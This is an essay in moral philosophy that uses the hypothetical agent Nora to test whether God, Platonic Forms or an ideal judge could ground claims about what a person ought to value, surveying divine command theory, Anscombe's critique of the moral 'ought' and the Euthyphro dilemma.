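# Whether God, Platonic Forms or an ideal judge can settle what an agent should value

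## The argument and the terms it depends on

Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean, what would make them true and how anyone could know them. Someone who asks what fact, if any, would settle an ethical dispute, such as whether a particular lie was wrong, is doing metaethics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the field also covers how moral standards could give people reasons to follow them.

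Much advice about what a person ought to value can be read as a modest claim. A doctor who tells a smoker that he ought to value his health may mean only that he would value it more if he pictured the last years of someone with lung disease. Some people make the bolder claim that a person ought to value certain things even if no amount of careful thought would bring her to value them. Religious thinkers have often traced such claims to the commands of God. Platonists traced them to Forms such as the Good, which are unchanging, non-physical entities that make particular things what they are. Anyone who believes in neither God nor Forms has to find another source for the bolder claim or give it up.

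Nora, a hypothetical agent, knows every relevant fact, including what a broken wrist feels like and that strangers feel it just as she does. She has vividly imagined their pain, reasons without error, and has consistent values. She loves her friends and her work, but strangers' pain leaves her indifferent, even after she has thought it through. She takes no pleasure in it, but she would not cross the road to stop it unless a friend asked her to. Her sister tells her that she ought to care. The sister cannot mean that Nora has missed a fact or would change her mind with more thought, because the case rules out both. If the sister is right, something else makes her right. Whether anyone like Nora exists does not matter here, because the case serves only to rule out ignorance and muddled thinking as explanations of indifference, which leaves the bolder claim that Nora ought to care anyway.

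### The argument in five steps

One argument goes from the premise that there is no God and there are no Forms to the conclusion that the sister is wrong, and then to a conclusion about which standard does apply to Nora.

1. To say truly that a person should value what she would not value on reflection, one needs an authority independent of her.
2. The candidates for that authority are God and Platonic Forms.
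3. Neither exists.
4. So no claim of this kind has a ground.
5. So a person's reflective values, meaning the values she would hold after gaining full information, imagining things vividly and removing inconsistencies, are the only standard for her.

Two well-known writers defended much of this argument but did not take its last step. The French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre (1946), in *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, rejected God and the Forms together. He was criticizing French professors who, around 1880, proposed to drop God as a useless and burdensome hypothesis while keeping honesty and the other norms in what he called "an intelligible heaven". Sartre answered that this heaven disappears along with God, since no perfect mind is left to think the good. But a Platonic Form does not need a mind to think it, so an atheist Platonist can accept Sartre's premise and keep the Forms. Rejecting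 the Forms takes a separate argument, such as J. L. Mackie's objection that objective values would be utterly unlike anything else in the universe.

The American law professor Arthur Leff came closest to the argument above in "Unspeakable Ethics, Unnatural Law" (1979), which Connor (2008) reproduces in *Comments on Arthur Leff's "Unspeakable Ethics, Unnatural Law"*. Leff reasoned that to call an act wrong is to evaluate it, and that an evaluation requires an evaluator. One can ask who gave any evaluator the power to judge, a question Leff called "the grand sez who". Only a judge whom nobody else can judge would end the questioning, and such a judge would be God.

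Leff explained God's special position with the idea of a performative utterance, which brings about the thing it mentions. Someone who says "I apologise" thereby apologises. Performatives work only under rules that give the speaker the necessary power, so an impostor dressed as a priest may pronounce a couple married without marrying them. In ethics the dispute is over who has the power to set the rules, so no human being can make an act wrong by declaring it wrong. God would need no prior rule to have that power. If God does not exist, only people remain, and Calhoun (2004), in *Grounding Normative Assertions*, quotes Leff's summary of their position: "From the world, only a man can evaluate a man".

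This logic has a gap, though Calhoun considers it unassailable. Every evaluation requires an evaluator, just as every measurement requires a measurer, yet a bridge has a length before anyone measures it. Leff needs the further claim that nothing is good or bad until somebody judges it so, which believers in mind-independent moral facts deny. He answered theories that call some state of the world good without naming a judge by saying that the state must be good *to* someone, but this restates the disputed claim.

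### Grounds, authorities and reflection

"Ground" has a technical sense in step 4. One fact grounds another when the second holds because of the first, not when the first merely accompanies the second or is evidence for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysical Grounding* (2014) gives the example of truck drivers who are on strike in virtue of picketing. Picketing is not the same thing as striking, since workers can also strike by following every safety rule to the letter. Nor does picketing cause the strike; a quarrel over pay may have done that. A newspaper report of the strike is only evidence of it, since the drivers would be on strike without the report. Similarly, a manager who calls a meeting for three makes that the time, while a colleague who mentions the time only gives evidence of it.

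A believer can think of God as like the colleague, who knows what people should do and helps them find out, or like the manager, whose commands change what they should do. The legal philosopher John Gardner set the first view aside because it leaves God with no practical authority, and because the story of Abraham and Isaac is worth dwelling on only if a divine command can change what Abraham should do. In *Religion and Meta-Ethics*, Michael Smith uses the distinction to criticise a 2013 speech in which Pope Francis said that people cannot build bridges to one another while forgetting God. Smith allows that openness to God might help someone notice a reason to care about others. But families and community organisations can do that too, and whatever they help people notice was already there. If God only gave advice in Nora's case, her sister would still have to explain what makes the advice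 correct.

Normative authority is the standing to bind someone whether or not she accepts it, so it also differs from being obeyed. A lifeguard keeps her right to call swimmers in even when they ignore her whistle. Someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint obeys the robber, who had no right to it. Leff criticised legal theorists who identify the law with whatever rules people obey, arguing that their test validates every regime equally. His criticism also applies to religion. An all-powerful being could frighten Nora into spending her weekends at a hospice, but that would not settle whether she ought to care about the patients.

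An authority may also be hypothetical. Some philosophers define right and wrong by the reactions of an ideal observer, an imaginary judge who is fully informed and impartial. They do not believe that the judge exists, so they cannot appeal to the authority of a real one, and they have to explain how a reaction that nobody has could bind Nora. Similarly, a tenant whose landlord would have agreed to a dog if she had asked has good reason to expect permission but does not yet have it.

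What a person wants now may differ from what she would want on reflection. Suppose a man with a peanut allergy orders a curry without knowing that it contains peanuts. He would not want it if he knew. A waiter who warns him needs no authority over him, because the man already cares about staying alive. Nobody can help Nora in this way, because her present values are the same as the values she would have on reflection.

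### From the fourth step to the fifth

Suppose the first four steps are sound. Nora's sister then has no ground for saying that Nora ought to care about strangers. But these steps only rule out one kind of claim. They do not support the fifth step, which makes the positive claim that Nora's reflective values are the standard for her. Similarly, if a club has no dress code, nobody can truly tell a member that the club requires a tie, but it does not follow that the club requires him to wear whatever he would choose after careful thought.

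The step from (4) to (5) needs a further premise, roughly that if nothing outside a person has authority over what she should value, then what she would value on reflection has that authority. Idealising subjectivists, who hold that something is valuable relative to an agent because her idealised self would value it, accept something like this premise. They can defend it on the grounds that reflective values are at least the agent's own.

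The added premise is hard to reconcile with step 1, however. Suppose Nora's brother drinks every evening but would want to stop if he reflected fully. According to (5), he ought to value sobriety, although he does not now. If an "ought" that goes against a person's actual values always needs an authority independent of him, his reflective self is a poor candidate because it is a version of him. If such an "ought" needs an outside authority only when it also goes against his reflective values, then someone has to explain why an "ought" based on his reflective values is exempt.

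Leff thought that it deserved none. He imagined one person whose moral view is mature and consistent, and another who has never thought about his own view and would find it full of contradictions if he did. Most people would give more weight to the first. Leff replied that they are entitled to do so only if someone has the power to declare careful ethical views better than sloppy ones, and he asked who had that power and how they got it. He treated consistency as one more value that a person may or may not hold, so pointing out contradictions to someone who does not mind them does not show that he is ethically mistaken. Many philosophers would object that a person who does not care whether her views contradict each other does not really have views. But this objection supports only a minimal requirement of consistency, which is much less than the full information and vivid imagination that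 go into reflective values.

Several other positions are compatible with (4). The judge Richard Posner, whose views Calhoun discusses at length, compared a moral assertion to a report that the temperature in Chicago is 35 degrees, in that both state local facts. Posner would call a man who asserted a right to kill infants a lunatic or a monster, and a violator of the prevailing code, but would not call him immoral in any further sense. On this view, the local moral code remains as a standard even without God or the Forms. The atheist philosopher Joel Marks went further, arguing in Philosophy Now that commands make no sense without a commander, and that since there is no God "there is no morality". In a sequel, *An Amoral Manifesto Part II*, he held that desire alone moves people, but denied that this makes everyone an egoist. His claim about what moves people does not settle what they ought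 to value. Sartre wrote that without God a man finds nothing to depend upon "either within or outside himself", which rules out an inner authority as well as an outer one.

Accepting (5) also creates a problem in disputes between people. Leff observed that if each person is her own final authority, nobody can rank one person's values against another's when they conflict. The stranger with the broken wrist wants help, Nora wants to go home, and each is right by the only standard that applies to her. Phillip Johnson discusses Leff in *Nihilism and the End of Law*, published in First Things, and describes the resulting worry as how to persuade other people that anything forbids what they want to do to us. This problem does not refute (5), because its defenders never promised that different people's values would be compatible. They can add that people who disagree may still bargain.

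### Replies to the earlier steps

Believers reply by rejecting step 3, the claim that neither God nor the Forms exist. Calhoun agrees with Leff that human authority cannot ground morality, and writes that the Golden Rule has only one meaningful foundation, the will of God. Marks and Calhoun thus agree that without God there is no binding morality, but Calhoun keeps the morality while Marks gives it up. Elizabeth Anscombe, a Catholic, likewise tied moral obligation to belief in a divine lawgiver. An atheist can also reject step 3 by defending the Forms.

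Others reply that step 2 leaves out some candidates. Besides the ideal observer, philosophers have proposed reason, agreement among people, and mind-independent moral facts that are not Platonic Forms.

Smith offers a way of rejecting step 1. He recounts that for much of the twentieth century, most metaethicists thought that evidence could favour a belief but that nothing could favour a basic desire in the same objective sense. On that view, someone who said that a stranger's suffering favours wanting it to stop was only expressing a further desire. Smith says that most metaethicists now accept reasons for desiring as well as reasons for believing. Reasons for desiring can consist in the non-ethical nature of a state of affairs, such as what it is like to lie in the road with a broken wrist. The goodness of a state of affairs may consist only in there being a reason to desire it. Nobody has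 to issue these reasons, just as nobody has to issue the reasons for believing that the earth is round. If this is correct, the sister needs no authority, and Nora is failing to respond to a reason, much as a person might fail to respond to evidence.

The main positions in metaethics differ over which step to reject.

| Position | What would make it true that Nora ought to care | Response to the argument |
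|---|---|---|
| Divine command theory | God's command that people care | Rejects step 3 |
| Moral realism | A moral fact that does not depend on anyone's attitudes; for non-naturalists, one that the sciences do not study | Rejects step 1, 2 or 3, depending on the version |
| Ideal observer theory | The reaction of a fully informed and impartial judge, if there were one | Rejects step 2 |
| Constructivism | The result of a certain standpoint or procedure of reasoning | Rejects step 2 in versions that reach beyond the agent's own values |
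| Idealising subjectivism | Nora's own reflective values, which do not include caring | Accepts step 5 |
| Error theory | Nothing, because moral judgements presuppose an authority that nothing has | Accepts step 4, rejects step 5 as a claim about what binds her |
| Expressivism | No moral fact; the sister is expressing an attitude or a plan | Rejects step 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* entry groups the opponents of realism under noncognitivism (which includes expressivism), error theory and non-objectivism, and warns against confusing non-objectivism with relativism. Ideal observer theory, for example, is non-objectivist because it makes right and wrong depend on the reactions of an imaginary mind, but it need not be relativist, since it can give the same verdict on Nora whoever asks and wherever she lives.

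Much of the disagreement about Nora is about what a reason is. Reasons internalists, as PhilPapers' *meta ethics* page defines them, hold that something can be a reason for an agent only if it connects suitably with her motivations, or with those she would have after ideal deliberation. Externalists deny this. For an internalist, strangers' pain as such gives Nora no reason to care, because in the case as described she has no motivation it could connect with. An externalist can say that Nora has a reason to care but fails to recognize it. Smith mentions another line of thought, on which having certain desires is part of being an optimally functioning agent. If concern for others is one of those desires, Nora is not fully rational, even though she knows all the facts and her values are consistent.

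## How a command from God could create an obligation

Nora's sister might say that Nora ought to care about strangers because God has commanded people to love their neighbours. If God exists and gave that command, it could bind Nora regardless of what she would want on reflection. Divine command theory, the view that acts are obligatory because God commands them, is an attempt to explain how.

In this theory, God has certain attributes, above all goodness and love for his creatures. He performs an act of will, such as commanding something, and the people it concerns acquire a new obligation once the command reaches them. The American philosopher Robert Adams, whose *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999) is the most influential modern statement of the theory, set conditions for the communication. God must intentionally cause a sign, intending to give a particular command by it, and the audience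 must be able to understand the sign as conveying that command. A verse of scripture would qualify, and many defenders also count the promptings of conscience.

Mark Murphy's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Theological Voluntarism* (2002, revised May 2025) distinguishes normative from metaethical versions of the theory. In a normative version, everyone has one basic duty, to obey God, and God's commands determine what else they must do. Similarly, a private who has a duty to obey lieutenants acquires a duty to dig a trench when a lieutenant orders it. Such a view explains every duty except the duty to obey. A metaethical version is more ambitious. It explains what it is for any act to be obligatory, without assuming that there are any obligations.

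Most current defenders apply the theory only to obligation and related properties such as permission and wrongness. Philip Quinn once extended it to all moral properties, but later followed Adams and William Alston in leaving out goodness and virtue. Because goodness then doesn't depend on God's commands, it can give him reasons to command one thing rather than another, which is the usual answer to the charge that his commands would be arbitrary.

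### Commands, intentions and desires

Adams holds that God has to issue a command to create an obligation. Others think it is enough for God to intend that someone act or, in Christian Miller's version, to desire it. One objection to the intention view is that a rational, all-knowing God would not intend what he knows will not happen, so nobody could violate an obligation. Defenders reply with a distinction from Thomas Aquinas, who says that God wills everyone's salvation when considering people apart from their particular circumstances, but not when taking into account that some have rejected him. Obligations could depend on the first kind of willing, which people can frustrate.

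Adams bases obligation on God's commands rather than his will, partly because commands leave room for acts beyond duty. If God would like a woman to give her house to a homeless family but does not command it, giving it away is admirable but not required. Adams also thinks it unfair for people to incur guilt by failing to guess God's unexpressed wishes. Philosophers who base obligation on God's will can also leave room for acts beyond duty, by separating what God intends people to do from what he merely prefers. Murphy replies to the fairness argument that a husband who never empties the dishwasher cannot excuse himself by pointing out that his wife did not tell him to.

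Murphy also imagines Mary, whose community has no practice of commanding, although its members can tell one another what they intend. If God could obligate Mary to help a neighbour just by letting her know that he intends her to, then obligations don't need commands. Murphy considers the dispute far from settled, and in 2022 he described another option, in which God makes rules instead of giving commands. Legal philosophers since H. L. A. Hart have mostly regarded laws as rules, and a rule-maker, unlike a commander, can plausibly bind himself. Murphy says this proposal is too new for anyone to have tested it properly.

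### Meaning, causation and identity

A defender also has to explain what connects God's act of will with the obligation. In 1973 Adams proposed that when Jews and Christians call an act obligatory, part of what they mean is that a loving God commands it. This has the awkward result that a believer who calls lying wrong and an atheist who denies it don't contradict each other, because they mean different things by "wrong". Many thoughtful believers have also denied that an act is obligatory only if God commands it, and it is hard to claim that they misunderstand their own moral words.

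Quinn proposed instead that God's will directly causes an obligation distinct from that will. Murphy objects that nothing else in ethics works this way. A promise affects what someone should do by being a reason, or part of a reason, to do it, not by causing a separate moral fact. The causal view also fails to give God any authority. When a person with authority gives an order, the fact that she gave it is itself a reason to comply. Someone who trips a fire alarm gives everyone in the building a reason to leave without having any authority over them, and God would be in the same position if God's commands only caused obligations.

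In 1979 Adams instead proposed that being wrong is the same property as being contrary to the commands of a loving God, just as being water is the same property as being H2O. People could talk and disagree about water before anyone knew its chemistry. Similarly, believers and atheists share a concept of wrongness. They agree that wrongness belongs to acts, that it is a reason to oppose them, and that torturing someone for fun is an example. They can still disagree about which property fits this description. Adams argued that, given traditional beliefs about God, being contrary to a loving God's commands fits it best, because this property is objective, covers roughly the acts that people already consider wrong, and is one that God could have arranged for people to know about.

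In Adams's theory, God is the Good itself, and other things are good by resembling him. Adams separates obligation from goodness because he thinks obligation is social. Suppose the balance of moral reasons is slightly against walking on a lawn, but nobody should worry about it much or feel guilty for doing it. Adams says there is then no obligation to keep off. For Adams, having an obligation means being in a relationship with someone who actually demands something of you and can hold you to account for refusing. People make such demands on each other all the time, but moral demands are supposed to be impartial and to override everything else, and God is the obvious candidate to make them.

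Given this division, Nora's sister can say that if caring about strangers resembles God's love, then it is good and Nora has a reason to care, whether or not God has said anything about it. She can also say that Nora has an obligation to care only if God demands it.

Murphy has doubts about the comparison with water. A person can fully understand the word "water" without ever having heard of hydrogen. But if the concept of obligation includes a demand from someone with suitable authority, and only God could have such authority, then anyone who fully understands the concept should be able to see the connection with God by thinking about it. The theory would then be a claim about meaning again, and atheists who speak of moral obligation would not fully understand the term.

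### God's freedom and the supervenience of the moral

Murphy published a more technical argument against the identity version in 2002. It relies on the widely accepted principle that moral facts supervene on non-moral ones, meaning that two situations cannot differ morally without differing in some non-moral way. If one theft is wrong and another is not, there must be some non-moral difference between them, such as that the second thief was starving. *Supervenience and property-identical divine-command theory* (Almeida 2004) sets the argument out in steps, using T to stand for all the non-moral facts apart from God's commands.

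1. God's commands are free. Given exactly the same T, he could command one religious ritual or a slightly different one that is no better or worse.
2. By the identity theory, the first ritual is obligatory in one of these possible worlds and the second in the other.
3. So the two worlds differ morally although T is the same in both.
4. Supervenience rules this out unless the worlds also differ in some non-moral fact.

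The natural response is that they do differ in a non-moral fact, namely what God commanded. Murphy argues that defenders of the identity theory cannot say this, because if being commanded by God is the same property as being obligatory, then it is a moral property, not a non-moral one.

Almeida replies that a property can depend on one it is identical with. Being water is the same property as being H2O, but whether something is water depends on whether it is H2O. He also points out that Murphy's inference works equally well in reverse. Being commanded by God is a descriptive property, so if obligation is identical with it, obligation is descriptive too. This seems right, because anyone who identifies a moral property with one that can be described in non-moral terms has already denied that moral and descriptive properties are separate. Almeida's other argument, that identical properties cannot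 safely replace each other in statements about supervenience because the relation does not generally run in both directions, is less convincing. If two names refer to the same property, things cannot differ in one without differing in the other.

A later paper, *Divine Command Theory and Moral Supervenience*, offers a reply to Murphy's argument that works even if commands count as moral facts. Commands have to be communicated, and communication leaves non-moral traces. If God had told Moses that people must not love money, instead of telling them not to covet, the marks on the stone tablets would have been different. The marks do not make coveting wrong, but supervenience requires only that every moral difference come with some non-moral difference. Since Adams already holds that commands must be communicated, his version appears to survive the argument.

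### Why anyone should obey God

A more familiar difficulty is explaining why anyone has a duty to obey God. If the duty comes from a divine command, one can ask why anyone must obey that command. If it does not, at least one obligation has a source other than divine command.

The identity theory removes part of the problem. If being obligatory is being commanded by God, then asking why people are obliged to do what God commands is like asking why water contains hydrogen. But Nora can still ask what reason she has to do what God commands. Adams cites God's goodness, the value of a relationship with him, and what he has done for people. These reasons do not come from commands. This is consistent with Adams's theory, which is about obligations and not all reasons.

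Craig (2025), in *M. Huemer's Criticism of Divine Command Theory*, responds to the philosopher Michael Huemer's objection that divine command theory never explains why anyone should obey God. Craig argues that every explanation stops somewhere, and that a theory that stops at the commands of a perfectly good being goes deeper than its rivals. He also suggests that God may have commanded people to obey everything he commands, including that very command. Huemer thought this was circular and said he could equally say, "you're morally obligated to obey my commands, because I command you to do so". Craig replies that Huemer, unlike God, is not the paradigm of goodness.

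That response makes the self-including command unnecessary. Someone who doubts that God's commands bind her will also doubt that this one does, and God's goodness already distinguishes God's commands from Huemer's. The response then depends on whether perfect goodness gives its possessor the right to give orders. A very wise and kind neighbour would give excellent advice, but would have no right to order Nora to spend her Saturdays at a hospice. Murphy similarly asks what would entitle God, and God alone, to hold people to account.

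### People whom the commands do not reach

On Adams's theory, a command from God creates an obligation only if it is successfully communicated. Danaher, in *In Defence of the Epistemological Objection to Divine Command Theory*, argues that this leaves reasonable non-believers without moral obligations, because they cannot recognise anything as a command from God. These are people who have looked honestly for the truth about God and have not come to believe, or who grew up where the question never arose. It is hard to believe that they have no moral obligations.

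The usual reply is that people need to know only what God commands, not that God commands it. Glenn Peoples suggests that God might convey the wrongness of murder through conscience, which works whether or not people know where it came from. Danaher objects that causing someone to believe that murder is wrong is not the same as commanding her not to murder. He argues that a shopper can see that something is a carrot, but has to know how the farmer grew it to recognise it as organic. Likewise, a person cannot recognise something as a moral obligation without knowing that it came from God.

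The comparison does not quite support his conclusion, because an unlabelled organic carrot is still organic. Danaher answers that a moral obligation, unlike a carrot, exists only if it is successfully communicated. But his disagreement with Peoples is over whether communication can succeed without knowledge of the source.

C. Stephen Evans, another defender of the theory, gives an example that better supports the believer. A hiker lost near the border between Iraq and Iran sees a sign forbidding people to leave the path. He does not know whether Iraq, Iran or a private landowner put it there, but he may reasonably conclude that he must stay on the path. Danaher points out that the hiker at least knows he is reading an order, and that someone with authority over the land probably wrote it. A non-believer can have a guilty conscience without thinking that anyone is ordering her to do anything.

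A defender can avoid the objection by saying that God's intentions create obligations whether or not anyone hears of them. But then people would be guilty for failing to guess at unexpressed wishes, which Adams considered unfair. Danaher allows that a believer might instead deny that reasonable non-believers exist. The objection about non-believers does not apply to Nora. She knows all the relevant facts, so if God has commanded people to care about strangers, she knows it.

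Psychopaths are a harder case for any reply that relies on conscience. Some of them reason well and can recite the rules of their society, but feel no guilt and regard the rules as other people's customs. If non-believers receive God's commands through conscience, then a non-believing psychopath has not received them, and it seems to follow that he does nothing wrong when he tortures someone. A defender might reply that the psychopath has heard from parents, teachers and scripture that torture is forbidden, and that Adams requires only that the audience *could* understand the sign as a command. This is plausible for a psychopath who understands what an order from God would be. If he lacks even that understanding, the defender cannot call the torture wrong, but can still call it horrible, because for Adams an act can be horrible without being forbidden by a command. Other theories face the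 same difficulty if they hold that people have only the obligations they can recognise.

### Whether ordinary reasons are enough

In *Divine Commands Are Unnecessary for Moral Obligation*, Erik Wielenberg (2022) accepts much of Adams's theory and tries to show that it makes divine commands unnecessary. He imagines that he has solemnly promised his wife to stop staying out late drinking, which has damaged their marriage. Early one evening, he is in a bar with companions who are turning to hard liquor, and he can foresee that he may well take part in a murder if he stays. Adams agrees that murder would be horrible even without a command against it, and that people have reason to honour relationships they value. So Wielenberg has decisive reasons to go home. If he stays, he deserves blame, he ought to feel guilty, and his wife is entitled to hold it against him. Adams himself uses these features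 to identify obligations. A divine command would add another reason to go home, but the reasons Wielenberg already has are sufficient.

The case lacks a demand, since he made a promise and nobody ordered him to do anything. Adams could therefore say that the promiser has excellent reasons to leave but no obligation. Wielenberg answers that this makes the dispute merely verbal. Murphy argues similarly, using the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's idea of a protected reason, which is a reason to do something together with a reason to disregard some of the considerations against it. An officer's order gives a soldier such a reason. If a promise can give one too, it seems to matter little whether we call the result an obligation.

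Adams's best reply is that some obligations do seem to need a person who can hold the agent to account. But in the bar case, Wielenberg's wife is such a person. Murphy asks more generally why the whole community of rational beings could not have the standing that Adams reserves for God.

Wielenberg's example is nevertheless an easy case for his view, because he made a promise to someone he loves, while Nora has promised the stranger nothing and does not value any relationship with him. In an earlier book, Wielenberg argued that a person who could prevent a baby's torture by lifting a finger would be obliged to do so simply because the torture is so bad. That argument would apply to Nora only if the stranger's pain is bad regardless of what she cares about, and an atheist needs an account of that badness other than Adams's.

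### Anscombe's claim that "ought" is a survival

The English philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe doubted that secular philosophers were entitled to use the moral "ought". In "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958) she contrasted it with the ordinary "ought" in "the machine ought to be oiled", which means only that the machine will run badly otherwise. The moral "ought" is supposed to bind people whatever they want. Anscombe thought that it had acquired this sense from the belief in a divine law, and that philosophers had kept the word after giving up the belief. She compared them to people who still called each other criminals after criminal law and criminal courts had been abolished and forgotten. The word might still carry a strong feeling of condemnation, but it would no longer have a sense. She advised dropping the moral "ought" if that was psychologically possible.

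She considered other possible sources for the law and rejected them. She objected that a society's norms can be appalling, and that someone who looked to nature for laws might conclude that people should eat the weaker. She denied that making laws for oneself, as Immanuel Kant proposed, is legislating, and she noted that people are not aware of having agreed to a social contract. She found an appeal to human virtues more promising, but thought it led back to Aristotle's ethics, which had no moral law.

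Lowder (2025), in *Is Divine Law Indispensable to Moral Obligation?*, reconstructs Anscombe's case as an argument by elimination and offers eight objections. The most damaging is that her list of alternatives is incomplete. It omits the view that obligations rest directly on how bad certain things are, and it predates the contractualist theories of John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon, which do not require anyone to have signed a contract. Lowder also uses Anscombe's objection to contracts against her. Anscombe accepted that nobody can be under a law unless it has been made known to him, and divine law does not seem to have been made known to reasonable non-believers.

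Lowder also argues that if murder is wrong only because a divine law forbids it, then it is not wrong in itself, though Anscombe thought it was. This objection is weaker, because Anscombe could hold, like Adams, that murder is bad in itself and that the law makes it forbidden as well.

The objections show that Anscombe did not establish that obligation requires God. They are weaker against her historical account of "ought". A word can keep its force after people give up the beliefs that gave it that force, and if this has happened to "ought", people may find it forceful without being able to say why. But the origin of a concept does not settle whether something else can now support it.

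### Arguing from duties to God

Anscombe's conditional, that without God there are no moral obligations, is one that believers and atheists can share. Craig accepts it as Joel Marks does, but where Marks gave up morality, Craig's well-known moral argument concludes that God exists:

1. If God does not exist, there are no objective moral values or duties.
2. There are objective moral values and duties.
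3. So God exists.

Murphy notes that J. L. Mackie, an atheist, and George Mavrodes, a theist, agreed that the binding force of morality makes sense if there is a God and is unintelligible otherwise. Mackie allowed that objective values would be evidence for a god who created them, but he avoided that conclusion by denying that such values exist.

The conditional alone favours neither side. A person who accepts it must decide whether she is more confident that torture is objectively wrong or that there is no God. Many people are surer about torture, which gives the moral argument much of its appeal. But they may be just as sure that torture would be wrong in a godless world, which gives them reason to reject the conditional. Huemer uses the example of a burning child, whom it would surely be wrong to refuse to help even if God had commanded nothing.

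Craig replies that God exists necessarily and is essentially loving, so Huemer is asking about an impossible situation, and our intuitions do not tell us what would hold in one. He adds that statements about what would be true in such a situation may have no substantive truth value. This creates a problem for his own first premise, because if it means that there *would be* no duties if God did not exist, it is also about a situation he considers impossible. He could read it as an ordinary conditional about how things actually are, but then he needs a separate argument that only God could support duties, a claim Wielenberg and Lowder dispute.

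People who agree that ethics needs God may mean different things by "God". *Is Ethics Possible Without God?* (2025) defends the claim that ethics needs God but rejects divine command theory as crude. It uses "God" to mean a transcendent source of value, much like Plato's Good, which need not be a person who commands anything. By this definition, someone who believes in the Form of the Good believes in God, even if they call themselves an atheist.

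### What follows if God does not exist

An atheist can accept divine command theory, because the theory does not imply that God exists. Murphy compares it to the definition of sin as an offence against God. Someone can accept that definition, deny that there is a God, and conclude that nobody has ever sinned. If "obligatory" means "commanded by God", an atheist should likewise conclude that nobody has any obligations.

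The identity version has a less drastic consequence. Adams began with a shared concept of wrongness and then looked for the property that best fits it, given traditional beliefs about God. Someone without those beliefs can start from the same concept and look for another property. Almeida notes that utilitarians claim to have found that being obligatory is being maximally beneficial. If God does not exist, obligations are still real if some such property fits the concept well enough, though Adams was mistaken about what they are, and there are no obligations if no property fits.

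If God does not exist, goodness would also need another explanation, since nothing could be good by resembling God. Nora's sister could not then appeal to God's command, or to God's love as the standard that Nora's indifference fails to meet.

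## The Euthyphro dilemma and horrible commands

The best-known objection to divine command theory comes from Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, which is much older than the theory's modern versions. Euthyphro, a religious expert, is prosecuting his own father over the death of a labourer, and he assures Socrates that this is pious. When Socrates asks what piety is, Euthyphro answers that it is whatever the gods love. Socrates points out that the Greek gods quarrel, so one may love what another hates, and Euthyphro changes his answer to whatever all the gods love. Socrates then asks (at 10a in the standard numbering) whether the gods love the pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it.

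Euthyphro agrees that the gods love pious acts because they are pious. Socrates uses this to argue that being pious and being loved by the gods are different. A jar is a carried thing because someone carries it, not the other way round. Likewise, an act is god-loved because the gods love it. If being pious were the same as being loved by the gods, the gods would love pious acts because they love them, which explains nothing. Even if the gods love every pious act, Euthyphro still has not said what piety is.

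Socrates assumes here that two names for the same thing can replace each other after "because", which isn't always true. Someone who knows no chemistry may drink from a glass because it contains water, but not because it contains H2O. This problem doesn't arise when the reasons are those of an all-knowing God. If being obligatory is the same property as being commanded by God, and God knows this, then he cannot command honesty on the ground that it is already obligatory.

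Leibniz later asked Socrates' question about the God of monotheism, and Miller, in *Euthyphro Dilemma*, restates it as a question about obligation. Either God's commands make acts obligatory, or acts are obligatory independently of his commands and God commands them because he knows they are. Miller adds that a similar question arises for theories that base morality on the responses of an imaginary judge.

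### Commanding what is already right

If God commands honesty because it is right, something other than the command makes it right. God is then like the colleague who passes on the time of a meeting, and Nora's sister cannot say that his command makes it true that Nora ought to care. This answer contradicts divine command theory but is compatible with belief in God. The Mu'tazilites, an early school of Islamic theologians, and the Islamic philosopher Averroes accepted it. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius wrote in 1625 that natural law would keep some validity even if there were no God, though he thought it very wicked to suppose so.

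Other believers have objected that moral standards independent of God would limit his power and freedom, and that God would owe his own goodness to meeting them. Richard Swinburne replies that the basic moral truths are necessary, as the truths of logic are, so God's inability to make torture right no more diminishes his power than his inability to make a contradiction true. Swinburne thinks God's commands can still create duties. If God tells people to worship on Sundays and not on Tuesdays, they ought to, because they owe some consideration to a benefactor who made them and everything they have. This is what the previous section called a normative version of the theory, because the basic duty, which is owed to benefactors, was not created by God.

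### The arbitrariness argument

Some theologians have said instead that acts are right only because God commands them. Martin Luther wrote that God's will has no cause or reason that could serve as a rule for it. William of Ockham held that God could command people to hate him, and Descartes agreed. The Muslim theologian al-Ghazali defended a similar view of God's will.

Few philosophers now want to say that God commands things for no reason. Jason Thibodeau, in Secular Frontier's *The Euthyphro Dilemma, Part 2*, argues that allowing God reasons creates a different problem:

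1. Either God has reasons for his commands or his commands are arbitrary.
2. Arbitrary commands cannot ground moral obligations.
3. If God has reasons for his commands, those reasons are reasons for us too, independently of the commands.
4. If we have reasons that are independent of God's commands, then those reasons ground our obligations and the commands do not.
5. So God's commands do not ground our obligations, whether or not he has reasons for them.

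Thibodeau uses "reason" to mean a consideration that counts in favour of doing something, not a motive. A hiring manager who rejects applicants because of their race has an obvious motive, but his decisions are arbitrary because race has no bearing on who can do the job. Similarly, God's commands could still be arbitrary even if he had a motive for them.

Thibodeau supports premise 2 by pointing out that anyone who has an obligation has at least some reason to fulfil it. If nothing counted in favour of commanding honesty over lying, it is hard to see why the command would give anyone a reason to be honest. Arbitrary decisions do often create good reasons. If a government tosses a coin and chooses the left side of the road, drivers have an excellent reason to keep left, but they already had a reason to want everyone on the same side, and the coin settled only which side. An objection based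 on such cases would help a defender who says that God chose between two equally good rituals, but not one who says that nothing counted in favour of his forbidding murder.

Premise 3 is more controversial. Thibodeau argues that if God has a reason to command people to help the afflicted, that reason must be some feature of helping them, such as the fact that it relieves suffering. He adds that reasons are universal, so a feature that counts in favour of the act for God should count in favour of it for anyone. He admits that this is not a proof, and invites readers to look for a reason to command an act that is not also a reason to do it.

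Someone can have a reason to give an order that is not a reason to do the thing ordered. A sergeant may order recruits to remake beds that are already neat, just to find out who obeys. On a common reading of the story of Abraham and Isaac, God also gave his command to test obedience. But tests cannot explain most of morality. If God forbids cruelty because of what it does to its victims, people have that reason to avoid cruelty whether or not he forbids it.

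Defenders of divine command theory therefore do better to attack premise 4. Miller suggests that the reasons for and against an act may conflict without settling what anyone must do, and that God's command settles it. God would then have reasons for his command, but the obligation would still come from the command. This is plausible for questions like how much of their income people should give to charity, but less so for torturing a child for fun, since it's hard to think of any reason in favour of it that a command would have to overrule.

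Some defenders want to avoid saying that God follows moral reasons. Miller describes the view that God forbids torture because it is unloving, which is a reason for him only because his nature is perfect love. On this view, no independent moral standard guides him. But a critic can reply that torture is wrong because it is unloving, and that God's command adds nothing.

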